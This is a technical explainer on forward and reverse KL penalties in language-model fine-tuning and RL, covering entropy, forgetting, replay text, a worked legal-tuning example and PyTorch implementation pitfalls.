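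They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Bird, Spider (a different set of database tasks), and six mathematics benchmarks. The "single" columns give the accuracy of one answer generated without random sampling, a form of pass@1. The mathematics column averages pass@k scores with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, single | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
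|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the training task, forward and reverse KL did almost equally well, and every method ended below the base model at pass@16. But they differed in mathematics, where the model lost 12 points with reverse KL, more than it lost with no KL term, and no points with forward KL.

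Training on mathematics gave a similar ranking. Llama's average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO, 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 65.4 to 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL. Forward KL beat reverse KL by about 5 points for Llama and about 2 for Qwen.

The direction of the KL penalty may not be the only reason for these differences. A standard reverse KL term applies to the model's own answers on all problems, whereas DPH-RL applies its penalty to the base model's correct answers on mastered problems. Li and colleagues also used different penalty weights. They set the reverse KL weight to 0.01, because above 0.02 the model did no better than with DAPO, while Jensen–Shannon worked best at 0.2. No reward opposes the penalty on the mastered problems, so any divergence would be smallest there at p = p0. The floors derived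 above do not explain the results, because the pressure to change on those problems comes only from training on the other problems, through shared model parameters.

The choice of problems also had a large effect. Applying both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all 8,958 problems raised pass@16 to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, below that of GRPO. When the penalty applied only to the 692 problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts, single-answer accuracy on Bird was 61.4, and pass@16 was 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider. A fair test of KL direction would apply reverse KL to the same 692 problems and leave everything else unchanged.

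### Forward KL and entropy

There is now an exact result linking forward KL to entropy. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that when a student model has finished training on forward KL alone,

average entropy of student = average entropy of teacher + remaining forward KL

The student therefore never ends up with lower average entropy than its teacher on the training contexts. The network can scale every logit by the same factor by scaling its last weight matrix. At a minimum of the loss, a small change of this kind has no first-order effect on the loss. The gradient for each logit is p − p0, where p is the student's probability and p0 is the teacher's, so the logits must have the same average whether p or p0 weights them. Within each context, a token's log-probability differs from its logit only by a constant, so the same holds for log p.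 This makes the student's entropy, −Σ p log p, equal on average to its cross-entropy with the teacher, −Σ p0 log p. That cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, which is never negative.

The result also applies to SFT, where the training data act as the teacher. It predicts that a model's entropy will equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two closely matched in OLMo 2 models of several sizes, after pretraining and after SFT. Entropy still fell during SFT, because the SFT data were much more predictable than the pretraining data.

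That fall shows that the theorem does not guarantee that a fine-tuned model will be as varied as its base. When the penalty and the SFT loss use the same contexts, the theorem puts the model's entropy at or above that of their blended target, which can be well below the base model's. When the loss includes a reward, the identity no longer holds. Forward KL still works against a loss of variety in both cases.

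Reverse KL has no such identity. In simulations with a small model, reverse KL usually lowered entropy but raised it when the student was too limited to imitate the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman compared the two directions in language models by distilling three larger Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the training answers came from the student or the teacher. The source of the answers had an effect two to three times smaller than that of the KL direction. Each condition had only one run, but the pattern was consistent across conditions.

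They also point out that the two directions have nearly the same gradient when the student is close to the teacher. In the earlier four-token example, if B falls from 0.30 to 0.29 and A gains the difference, forward KL is 0.000253 nats and reverse KL is 0.000251. By the time B has fallen to 0.01, forward KL is about two and a half times reverse KL. Fine-tuning starts with p equal to p0, so the choice of direction makes little difference at first, or in any run where a strong penalty keeps the model close to its base, but it becomes important once the probabilities of some answers have changed a lot.

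### The case for a weaker penalty, or none

Researchers who drop the KL term from RL usually argue that it limits exploration because it penalizes the model for moving away from answers that do not work.

Some evidence also suggests that the usual reverse KL term does little to prevent forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) compared GRPO with a reverse KL weight of 0.05 to GRPO with no KL term, using Llama and Qwen models on three tasks. Gains on the trained task and losses on other tasks were similar with and without the penalty, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions, where it made a difference. The experiments did not include a forward KL penalty.

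*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes a simple case in which a model has to find a path between two points in a network and earns a reward of 1 for any valid path. The paper proves that without a KL term, the variety of the model's answers keeps falling in expectation even after every answer is correct. All answers then earn the same reward, but each update still raises the probability of whichever path the model just sampled, so chance differences build up and nothing in the loss reverses them. In the paper's experiments, a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 points eventually gave only one path for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued.

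With a reverse KL term, the same model kept many valid paths but did not reach full accuracy on its training pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is reasonably capable. When the base model is weak, the penalty prevents a valid step with a low base probability from becoming likely enough. They suggest this is why some researchers find KL terms useful and others find them harmful. The theory assumes that the next step depends only on the current point and the destination, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the effect in a large model.

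The objection applies differently to forward KL. In the example of the one-in-a-million answer, reverse KL at λ = 0.1 would hold the correct answer to a probability of 2.2 per cent, whereas forward KL would let it reach 90 per cent. But forward KL would also prevent the base model's errors from being removed, and together they would keep the other 10 per cent. Both penalties are therefore harmful when the base model is weak, because reverse KL holds down correct answers that were rare and forward KL preserves wrong answers that were common. This supports omitting either penalty on problems the base model usually gets wrong and keeping it on those it usually gets right.

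### Why some studies find that forward KL forgets

A forward KL penalty's target is the base model, which contains what the model could already do. Several recent papers link forward KL with forgetting and reverse KL with remembering, but they use "forward KL" to mean the SFT loss, which is the forward KL from the new training data to the model. Because that data contains only the new task, these findings don't necessarily contradict the case for a forward KL penalty.

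Chen and colleagues tested the common intuition that forward KL should forget less than reverse KL because it spreads probability over everything in its target. They used one bell curve (Gaussian distribution) to represent old knowledge and another to represent a new task, and measured learning and forgetting by how much the model's curve overlapped with each, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was a single bell curve that began on the old knowledge, forward KL did forget less. By the time the overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A single curve has to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task, but forward KL kept more of the overlap by stretching the curve across both.

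They then gave the model two bell curves, one already on the old knowledge and one free to move, with an adjustable share of probability for each. For the same gain of 0.9, forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the free curve and left the old one almost unchanged. The forward KL runs trained only on samples from the new task, so moving probability away from the old curve always lowered their loss. The reverse KL runs trained on the model's own samples.

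The language models behaved like the two-curve case. Chen and colleagues trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the RL method was GRPO. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

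| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

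A further experiment suggests that the direction of KL was not the cause. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written at the start of each epoch. They kept the SFT loss, which is a forward KL to the data, but the models forgot little or nothing and reached about the same accuracy as with ordinary SFT. They conclude that training on the model's own current answers protects RL from forgetting. They also report that the link Shenfeld and colleagues found between forgetting and KL from the base model did not always hold in their own runs.

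In their experiments, models still forgot a great deal when SFT used correct answers sampled from the base model once, before training. These answers were close to the base model's own behaviour on the new task, but this did not protect the other tasks. A forward KL penalty could do better because it uses the base model's full probabilities, which give the model much more information than sampled answers. However, a target close to the base model may not be enough if all the prompts come from the new task.

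Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved that minimising forward KL on new data alone removes the old behaviour in a similar model with two components. Suppose the model already represents both behaviours perfectly, and training can adjust only m, the share of probability on the old one. If the two do not overlap, the forward KL from the new data to the model is −log(1 − m), which falls steadily as m falls, so the optimum is m = 0. They proved that the optimum is the same when the behaviours overlap. Reverse KL preserved the old behaviour in their analysis, but it had a different target, a mixture that already contained the old behaviour in the desired share, a. The optimum was m = a.

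Their formulas also show what happens when both directions have that mixture as their target:

forward KL = a·log(a/m) + (1 − a)·log [ (1 − a)/(1 − m) ]

reverse KL = m·log(m/a) + (1 − m)·log [ (1 − m)/(1 − a) ]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero at m = a, so neither causes forgetting at its optimum. With the same target, however, forward KL penalises severe forgetting more. When a = 0.5 and m = 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 nats and reverse KL is 0.64. As m approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL approaches 0.69.

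Adding a forward KL penalty towards the old behaviour changes the SFT loss to −log(1 − m) − λ·log m, apart from a constant. Its minimum is at m = λ/(1 + λ), the same floor as before. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan get an equivalent result by mixing old examples into the training data. The model then keeps the old behaviour in exactly the share it has in the data. In this idealised setting, a penalty with λ = 0.1 has the same effect as making one in eleven training examples an old one.

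They also identify a practical weakness of reverse KL. Training usually estimates it from the model's own samples, which seldom include behaviour that has become rare. If the old behaviour makes up 1 per cent of the model's outputs, 53 per cent of batches of 64 samples will contain no example of it, and the updates from those batches will not account for it. Drawing a tenth of each batch from old examples cuts this to 0.06 per cent, and reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient correct. Forward KL averages over the base model's answers, so its samples continue to include the old behaviour however rare it becomes in the fine-tuned model.

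The two-component models use a single share to divide all probability between old and new. They leave out the prompt, which usually makes clear which task a language model faces. With a prompt, a model can learn to solve arithmetic puzzles without writing fewer poems when someone asks for a poem. Forgetting in a real model comes largely from changes to shared weights, which neither analysis describes, so the proofs show what the losses reward but not how much a given model will forget.

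### Mixing the two directions

A developer who has both worries can add both penalties. In the reward formulas, the condition for the optimum becomes r(y) + λ₁·p0(y)/p(y) − λ₂·log [ p(y)/p0(y) ] = constant, where λ₁ is the weight on forward KL and λ₂ is the weight on reverse KL. This equation has no simple solution but is easy to solve numerically. The table applies it to the two earlier examples, with every weight equal to 0.1.

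| Penalty | Unrewarded answer, base probability 0.5 | Rewarded answer, base probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.00005 | 0.022 |
| Forward KL | 0.048 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0000000007 | above 0.999 |

Adding the forward and reverse KL penalties keeps the common answer likely and the rare one unlikely. But the sum also preserves common errors, as forward KL does, and limits rare discoveries, as reverse KL does. The mixtures in DPH-RL and f-DPO were divergences that lie between the two directions, so they did not test this sum.

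The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two and takes the mean of the two KL values. It cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is at most 0.07 and a reward difference of 1 easily outweighs it. It needs a larger weight to have a similar effect. At λ = 1, the unrewarded answer in the first example keeps a probability of 0.049. Like reverse KL, it also has a weaker pull on a token as the token becomes rare, so it is poor at restoring answers that training has already suppressed. It probably did well in DPH-RL largely because of the choice of problems, since it had no reward to outweigh on the mastered set.

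The α-divergences move from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. In the DPH-RL experiments, pass@16 on Spider rose with α, from 80.1 at α = 0.2 to 82.5 at 0.5 and 83.6 at 0.8, and forward KL reached 85.7. In f-DPO, variety also tended to rise with α, but accuracy rose and then fell, from 59.8 per cent at α = 0.3 to 61.7 at 0.5 and 57.4 at 0.7. Jensen–Shannon was the only mixture in f-DPO that nearly matched reverse KL's accuracy, but it added very little variety.

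Zucchet and Linderman studied a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence that ranges from forward KL to reverse KL. They used it to train Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, and the teacher was a copy of the model that had seen extra feedback. Entropy fell smoothly as the weight moved towards reverse KL and collapsed with pure reverse KL. Because the teacher was a running average of the student, any loss of variety fed back into the next target, which cannot happen with a frozen base model. As long as entropy did not collapse, the choice of weight changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

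In the small simulated model, entropy also changed smoothly with the mixing weight early in training, but after convergence it dropped abruptly at a certain weight. A mixture that looks like a safe compromise in a short trial may therefore behave much more like pure forward or pure reverse KL in a long run.

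## Choosing the text on which the penalty is computed

A forward KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the reference model only in the contexts where the developer computes it. A change to the weights that doesn't affect the predictions in those contexts doesn't change the penalty, even if it alters the model's behaviour elsewhere. The penalty protects other contexts only through generalisation from similar ones, and the extent of that generalisation has to be measured experimentally.

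The developer can compute the penalty on the fine-tuning examples, on general text such as a sample of the pretraining data, or on text that the base model generates. These options can add similar amounts of computation. By the usual estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the predictions and four to compute the gradient. Computing the base model's predictions takes another two. A penalty on the fine-tuning examples therefore adds about a third to the computation, because the fine-tuned model already processes those tokens. Each token of separate text adds eight operations per parameter, because both models have to process it. With one such token for every four tokens of fine-tuning examples, the total also rises by about a third.

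| Text | Extra computation | Where the penalty acts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | About a third | On the new task only | It resists the learning itself |
| General text, a quarter as much as the task text | About a third | On whatever the sample contains | The sample may not resemble the model's real use |
| Text from the base model, in the same amount | About a third, plus generating the text once | On what the base model tends to write | The team needs suitable prompts, and the text includes the base model's errors |

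### A penalty on the task alone

Computing the penalty on the fine-tuning examples requires no extra data, and Li and Hoiem did this with the new task's images for their classifiers. But on these examples the penalty works against the changes the developer wants. By the formula for the SFT optimum, a target token with a base probability of 0.01 could never rise above 0.10 at λ = 10, so λ has to stay small. A weight of 10 is feasible on separate text because that text contains no new answer to learn.

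Shenfeld and colleagues found a link between forgetting and forward KL on the new task, which gave some reason to hope that a small penalty there would be enough, but the correlation has not always held. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared KL on the training data with declines in instruction following and mathematics, using a Qwen and a Llama model. The paper describes the measure as the KL "between" the initial and fine-tuned models, which doesn't specify the direction. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another, BioASQ. Each correlation used only six data points, so neither result is firm.

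Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty of this kind in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English examples and computed the KL only on those examples. They describe it as the exact KL divergence between the outputs of the model and a frozen copy, but do not specify a direction. They then measured general ability on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and instruction following. They also tested three translation controls, which are requests for a formal or informal tone, for masculine or feminine forms, and for a longer or shorter translation. COMET, which appears in the results below, is an automatic measure of translation quality.

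| Training | COMET | General average | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| SFT with KL on the translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| SFT with general examples mixed in | 86.9 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| SFT with general and control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with control prompts worded differently from the test | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

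The penalty, with a weight of only 0.05, saved 2 of the 11 points that SFT lost on the general benchmarks and none of the 39 it lost on the controls. If it used forward KL, a perfectly flexible model would be guaranteed to keep only 5 per cent of each token's base probability at that weight, so a weak penalty may explain part of the failure. Scholz and colleagues had tried a range of weights on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The best settings saved 1.1 of 6.3 points on the Amharic task and 1.8 of 8.1 on the Arabic task, and the stronger penalties lowered translation quality.

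Their explanation is that the penalty limited drift only on translation inputs. The loss of the controls is more surprising, because the control prompts were also translation requests, with one added instruction. When asked for a formal Spanish translation, the original model used "usted", while the fine-tuned model used the informal "tú". The training examples contained no such instructions, so the model could stop following them without changing any prediction that the penalty covered.

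Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept far more general ability. It penalises changes to each weight in proportion to an estimate of how much that weight matters for some chosen text, which here was 10,000 general instruction examples. The estimate is the Fisher information F. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, the KL on a text is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Σ F(i) · (change in weight i)²

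and the approximation is the same for both directions. EWC is therefore a rough substitute for a KL penalty on general text, and with it the model lost 1.7 points where SFT lost 11. This is indirect evidence for computing the penalty on text from outside the task. It isn't a clean comparison, since EWC also differed from the KL penalty in its strength and in how it estimated F.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did not preserve the controls, even when Scholz and colleagues estimated the Fisher information F on control examples. They suspect that translation training keeps changing the weights that the controls depend on, but they did not measure this. Mixing 1,600 control examples into the training data preserved the controls best, but only when the test used the same wording as those examples. Protecting a skill may therefore require text that covers several ways of asking for it.

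### How replay relates to forward KL

Replay usually means mixing old text into the training data and applying the ordinary next-token loss to it. If the base model wrote the text, this has the same average gradient as forward KL. Let P0(x) and P(x) be the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model give to a whole text x. Then

KL(P0 || P) = average of [ log P0(x) − log P(x) ], over texts x that the base model samples

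As at a single position, only the second term has a gradient. Including its minus sign, this term is the next-token loss summed over the tokens of x. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation. When the text is sampled from the base model, the single-position penalties add up, on average, to the forward KL over whole texts.

The two methods have the same average gradient, but the gradient of the next-token loss on a single sample can be far from that average. In the earlier context, the base model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.09 and D 0.01. Before any fine-tuning, the two models agree, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The next-token loss uses only the token sampled from the base model as its target, so its gradient on A's logit is −0.40 if that token is A and 0.60 otherwise. This averages to zero with a standard deviation of 0.49,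 and reducing the standard deviation of the mean to 0.01 would take about 2,400 samples from similar contexts. The penalty avoids this noise because it uses the base model's probability for every token, but it needs more memory. Both methods still depend on which contexts are in the sample.

Sampling settings also matter more for next-token replay than for the penalty. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving A 0.79, B 0.20, C 0.02 and D 0.0002. Next-token training on such samples would teach the model these sharper probabilities, lowering B from 0.30 to 0.20. The penalty's target for B would still be 0.30, because the target comes from the base model's full output and the samples only supply contexts.

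### Text that the base model did not write

On text from another source, the two objectives differ even on average. Suppose a document continues with D in the context above. The next-token loss pushes the probability of D from 0.01 towards 1, while the penalty's target for D stays at the base model's 0.01, whichever token comes next in the document.

The choice of text could affect forgetting. *MixSD* (2026) proposes that a model can learn already likely tokens with little change to its weights, whereas unlikely tokens force changes that disrupt earlier behaviour. If this hypothesis is right, next-token replay on text to which the model assigns low probability would cause some of the drift it was meant to prevent.

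For a raw pretrained model, next-token replay on its own pretraining data should act much like the penalty. The model has already learned to predict this data, so over many similar contexts the real next tokens appear about as often as it predicts. After chat training, however, next-token loss on web pages pulls the model back towards its raw pretrained state, while a penalty on the same pages preserves the chat model's current predictions.

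Replay of this kind was already part of InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI mixed 10 per cent pretraining data into the supervised stage that prepared the models for RL. During RL it used about two million pretraining examples, eight times the number of RL episodes, and multiplied their gradient by 27.8. The objective also contained a KL penalty towards the supervised model. This was reverse KL, because it was computed on answers to customer prompts written by the model being trained.

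RL without the pretraining text lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's scores on reading comprehension. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuADv2 and 35.3 on DROP. The RL model scored 52.0 and 27.8, and adding the pretraining text raised these to 69.9 and 33.3. OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty in place of the pretraining text. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference, even a hundredfold increase in the penalty weight did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. OpenAI concluded that the pretraining text was critical. The experiment changed both the text and the direction of the divergence, so we can't infer from it how a forward KL penalty on pretraining text would have done.

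Later work suggests that much less pretraining text can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, used next-token loss and no KL. They pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. When pretraining text made up just 1 per cent of the mix, it prevented most of the forgetting, which they measured as a rise in loss on the pretraining data, and had little effect on the new domain. They fitted the rise with the formula

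rise in pretraining loss = A · D^b / [ (1 + B·r) · N ]^a + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and r the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants for each domain. For Free Law, a collection of court opinions, B is 263 and a is 0.78. In the formula, 1 per cent of replay therefore has the same effect as making the model 3.6 times larger. It divides the first term by 2.7, and 5 per cent divides it by 7.9. The constant E, about 0.06 nats, remains at any share.

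Researchers also compute KL penalties on separate text, usually to protect a model during a narrow change. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) removes particular training examples from a model's knowledge and computes forward KL on the remaining data, which it calls the standard choice for unlearning by gradient descent. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught models an invented verb, "blorked", using sentences built on ten templates. At every update they computed a penalty on 100 sentences drawn from a set of 10,000, about two thirds from Wikipedia and one third from books. Their formula is reverse KL. They searched weights between 1 and 5,000 and chose the one that gave the best predictions for the new verb. They included the penalty as a precaution against forgetting and did not set out to test it.

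### KL and self-generated text compared

Marek and colleagues compared forward KL, computed at each token of the replay text, with next-token loss. They tested each on real text and on text generated by the model itself. By default, the replay batch was a quarter the size of the task batch.

In their simplest test of self-generated replay, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. In the replay runs, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled old problems and answers from the copy, and included them in the training. The model then kept all its earlier skills without any stored examples.

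They then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, with a weight of 10 on the replay term. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and next-token replay was only slightly worse. This fits the argument above, since the model had either written the replay text or already learned to predict it.

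Choosing the text is harder for chat models, because their makers seldom publish the pretraining data, and a model trained only to answer may not write realistic user prompts. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the beginning of a text, and it still produced text that looked like pretraining data. The first three samples began as a clinical trial report, a history of the Cinderella story and a Python program. The researchers fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting as the average accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also used replay text from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3.

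With the KL penalty, the Llama model forgot almost nothing, whether the penalty was computed on OLMo data or on self-generated text. Next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token loss made the model learn an unfamiliar kind of text on top of Verilog, while the KL penalty only trained it to keep its predictions. They attribute the difference between KL and next-token loss on self-generated text to small batches and noisier gradients.

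This is the best evidence so far for a forward KL penalty on separate text, but most of the experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. Only the Verilog test used a model of a billion parameters or more, and its three benchmarks all measure knowledge. The replay text consisted of documents, so the results don't show whether a penalty on such text would also preserve a chat model's tone, refusals or handling of a long conversation.

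Even well-chosen text cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English and Spanish for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter reached the target loss in Spanish only when the penalty was weak, and then it severely forgot English. Small commercial models are the most likely to have this problem, because developers often train them for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

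Replay can also save some of the computation it adds. A low learning rate reduces forgetting too, but halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Marek and colleagues mixed replay text into each batch and trained on it with next-token loss. This let them use a high learning rate and reach the target sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate would otherwise cause.

### A worked choice for 10,000 legal examples

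Suppose a team is tuning a chat model on 10,000 legal questions with answers that average 500 tokens. One pass over the data is 5 million tokens, and the team plans three passes. The base model is the chat model before this tuning, and the team wants to keep its behaviour on topics other than law.

Most of the penalty text should be the chat model's own answers to general prompts. The team can take prompts from a public instruction dataset and replace the supplied answers with ones sampled from the model at temperature 1. The penalty would also preserve the old predictions on the supplied answers, but many of those answers contain phrasing that this model would never produce, so the penalty would partly protect predictions in contexts that don't arise in use. The team should also include some documents generated from the opening token alone, as in the Verilog experiment, to help preserve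 general knowledge.

The translation study suggests also including legal questions with an extra instruction, such as to reply in two sentences, use plain language or answer in Spanish. The model is at high risk of losing these skills because they are close to the training data. The prompts should vary in wording. The penalty also preserves the old legal content on these prompts, so where the team wants new content in a particular format, it should write training examples that show both.

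A replay batch a quarter of the size of the task batch comes to 3.75 million tokens over the three passes, or 7,500 texts of 500 tokens with no repeats. A reasonable split would be 4,500 general answers, 1,500 legal answers with extra instructions and 1,500 documents, plus a few hundred texts set aside for checking. No study has tested this split. Less text might be enough, since 1 per cent was enough for Bethune and colleagues. Similarly, in the translation study, adding 800 general examples to the 1,600 control examples raised the general average from 56.5 to 60.6, while mixing in some 909,000 general examples without the control examples gave 60.0. But even the full amount adds only about a third to the computation for a small training run, plus the computation needed to generate the 7,500 texts once.

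The team should leave the penalty off the legal examples at first, because it wants the model's legal answers to change. If those answers become too uniform, it can add a second, much weaker penalty on the legal examples, such as one with λ = 0.1.

Nothing preserves the model's old answers to ordinary legal questions, including correct points that the new examples omit. The penalty protects long conversations, tool use and less common languages only if the prompts include them. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 prompts has a 64 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 4,500. Random sampling could also miss prompts about safety and values, so these are worth choosing deliberately.

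Forward KL penalizes new habits only lightly. If the model starts opening an occasional recipe with a legal disclaimer, the penalty at the first token is small. The rest of the disclaimer follows a context that the base model's recipes never contained, so the penalty has no direct effect on it.

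## Computing the penalty correctly

Mistakes in the code for a KL penalty often produce a different penalty whose values still look plausible in the logs, and they seldom stop a training run.

### The procedure

In the pseudocode below, the task examples and the replay text come in separate batches, and `lam` is the penalty weight λ.

```
for task_batch, replay_batch in batches:
    task_loss = next_token_loss(model, task_batch)

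    with no_gradients():
        with adapter_switched_off(model):    # or run a separate frozen copy
            base_logits = model(replay_batch.tokens)
    logits = model(replay_batch.tokens)

    log_p0 = log_softmax(to_float32(base_logits))
    log_p  = log_softmax(to_float32(logits))
    kl = sum_over_vocabulary(exp(log_p0) * (log_p0 - log_p))
    penalty = sum(kl * mask) / sum(mask)

    loss = task_loss + lam * penalty
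    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The base model's pass runs without gradients, so the program doesn't have to store the intermediate results needed to update the weights. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices called an adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the base model, so the developer doesn't need to load a second copy, which would take 16 GB for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters. This works only if the frozen weights are the ones the developer wants to preserve. If an earlier round of training left its changes in a separate adapter, the developer has to merge that adapter into the weights first.

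Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, should be off in the base model's pass. Otherwise the penalty's target changes randomly from step to step.

The sum over the vocabulary gives one KL value per position. The mask is 1 where the value should count and 0 elsewhere. It should exclude padding (the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long) and the last token of each text, where the output predicts a token beyond the end of the text. In conversations, the developer may also exclude positions inside the user's prompt, because the model doesn't have to write prompts. The penalty doesn't use the actual next token, so it doesn't need the one-position shift between predictions and targets that the SFT loss needs.

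Dividing the summed KL by the number of unmasked positions keeps the meaning of λ the same for long and short texts. When a program adds up gradients over several small batches before each update, it should divide by the total number of unmasked positions in those batches. Suppose one small batch has 100 unmasked tokens with an average KL of 0.10 and another has 900 with an average of 0.02. The average over all the tokens is 0.028, but averaging the two batch averages gives 0.06.

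### The argument order in PyTorch

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a built-in function for the vocabulary terms, `F.kl_div(x, t)`. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, give its definition: x holds log-probabilities, t holds the target probabilities, and the function computes t · (log t − x) for each entry. The fine-tuned model therefore goes first, although the base model comes first in KL(p0 || p). With the option `log_target=True`, the target also consists of log-probabilities:

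```
F.kl_div(log_p, log_p0, log_target=True, reduction="none")   # forward KL
F.kl_div(log_p0, log_p, log_target=True, reduction="none")   # reverse KL
```

Swapping the arguments causes no error message. The swapped penalty also starts at zero and grows as the models diverge, and early in training it has nearly the same value as the correct one. A test with known numbers exposes the swap. If the base probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the fine-tuned ones are 0.89, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01, the terms should add up to 0.784, but the swapped call gives 0.317.

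Passing probabilities instead of log-probabilities as the first argument is easier to notice. With the same base probabilities for both models, the result would be −1.39 instead of zero.

The `reduction` setting can also change the size of the penalty. The default, `"mean"`, divides the sum by the number of entries in the whole array, so it also averages over the vocabulary. With 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, a nominal λ of 10 acts like a λ of about 0.00007. The option `"batchmean"` divides only by the size of the first dimension, which is the number of texts if the array is arranged by text, position and token. With `"none"`, the developer can sum over the vocabulary and apply the mask directly.

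### How much memory it takes

Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with 4 bytes per number, the logits of one model take

151,936 × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 2.5 GB

and those of both models take 5 GB. By comparison, the 16-bit weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version take about 3 GB. The log-probabilities, the products and the gradients can each need another array of 2.5 GB, so the peak may be several times higher than the logits alone.

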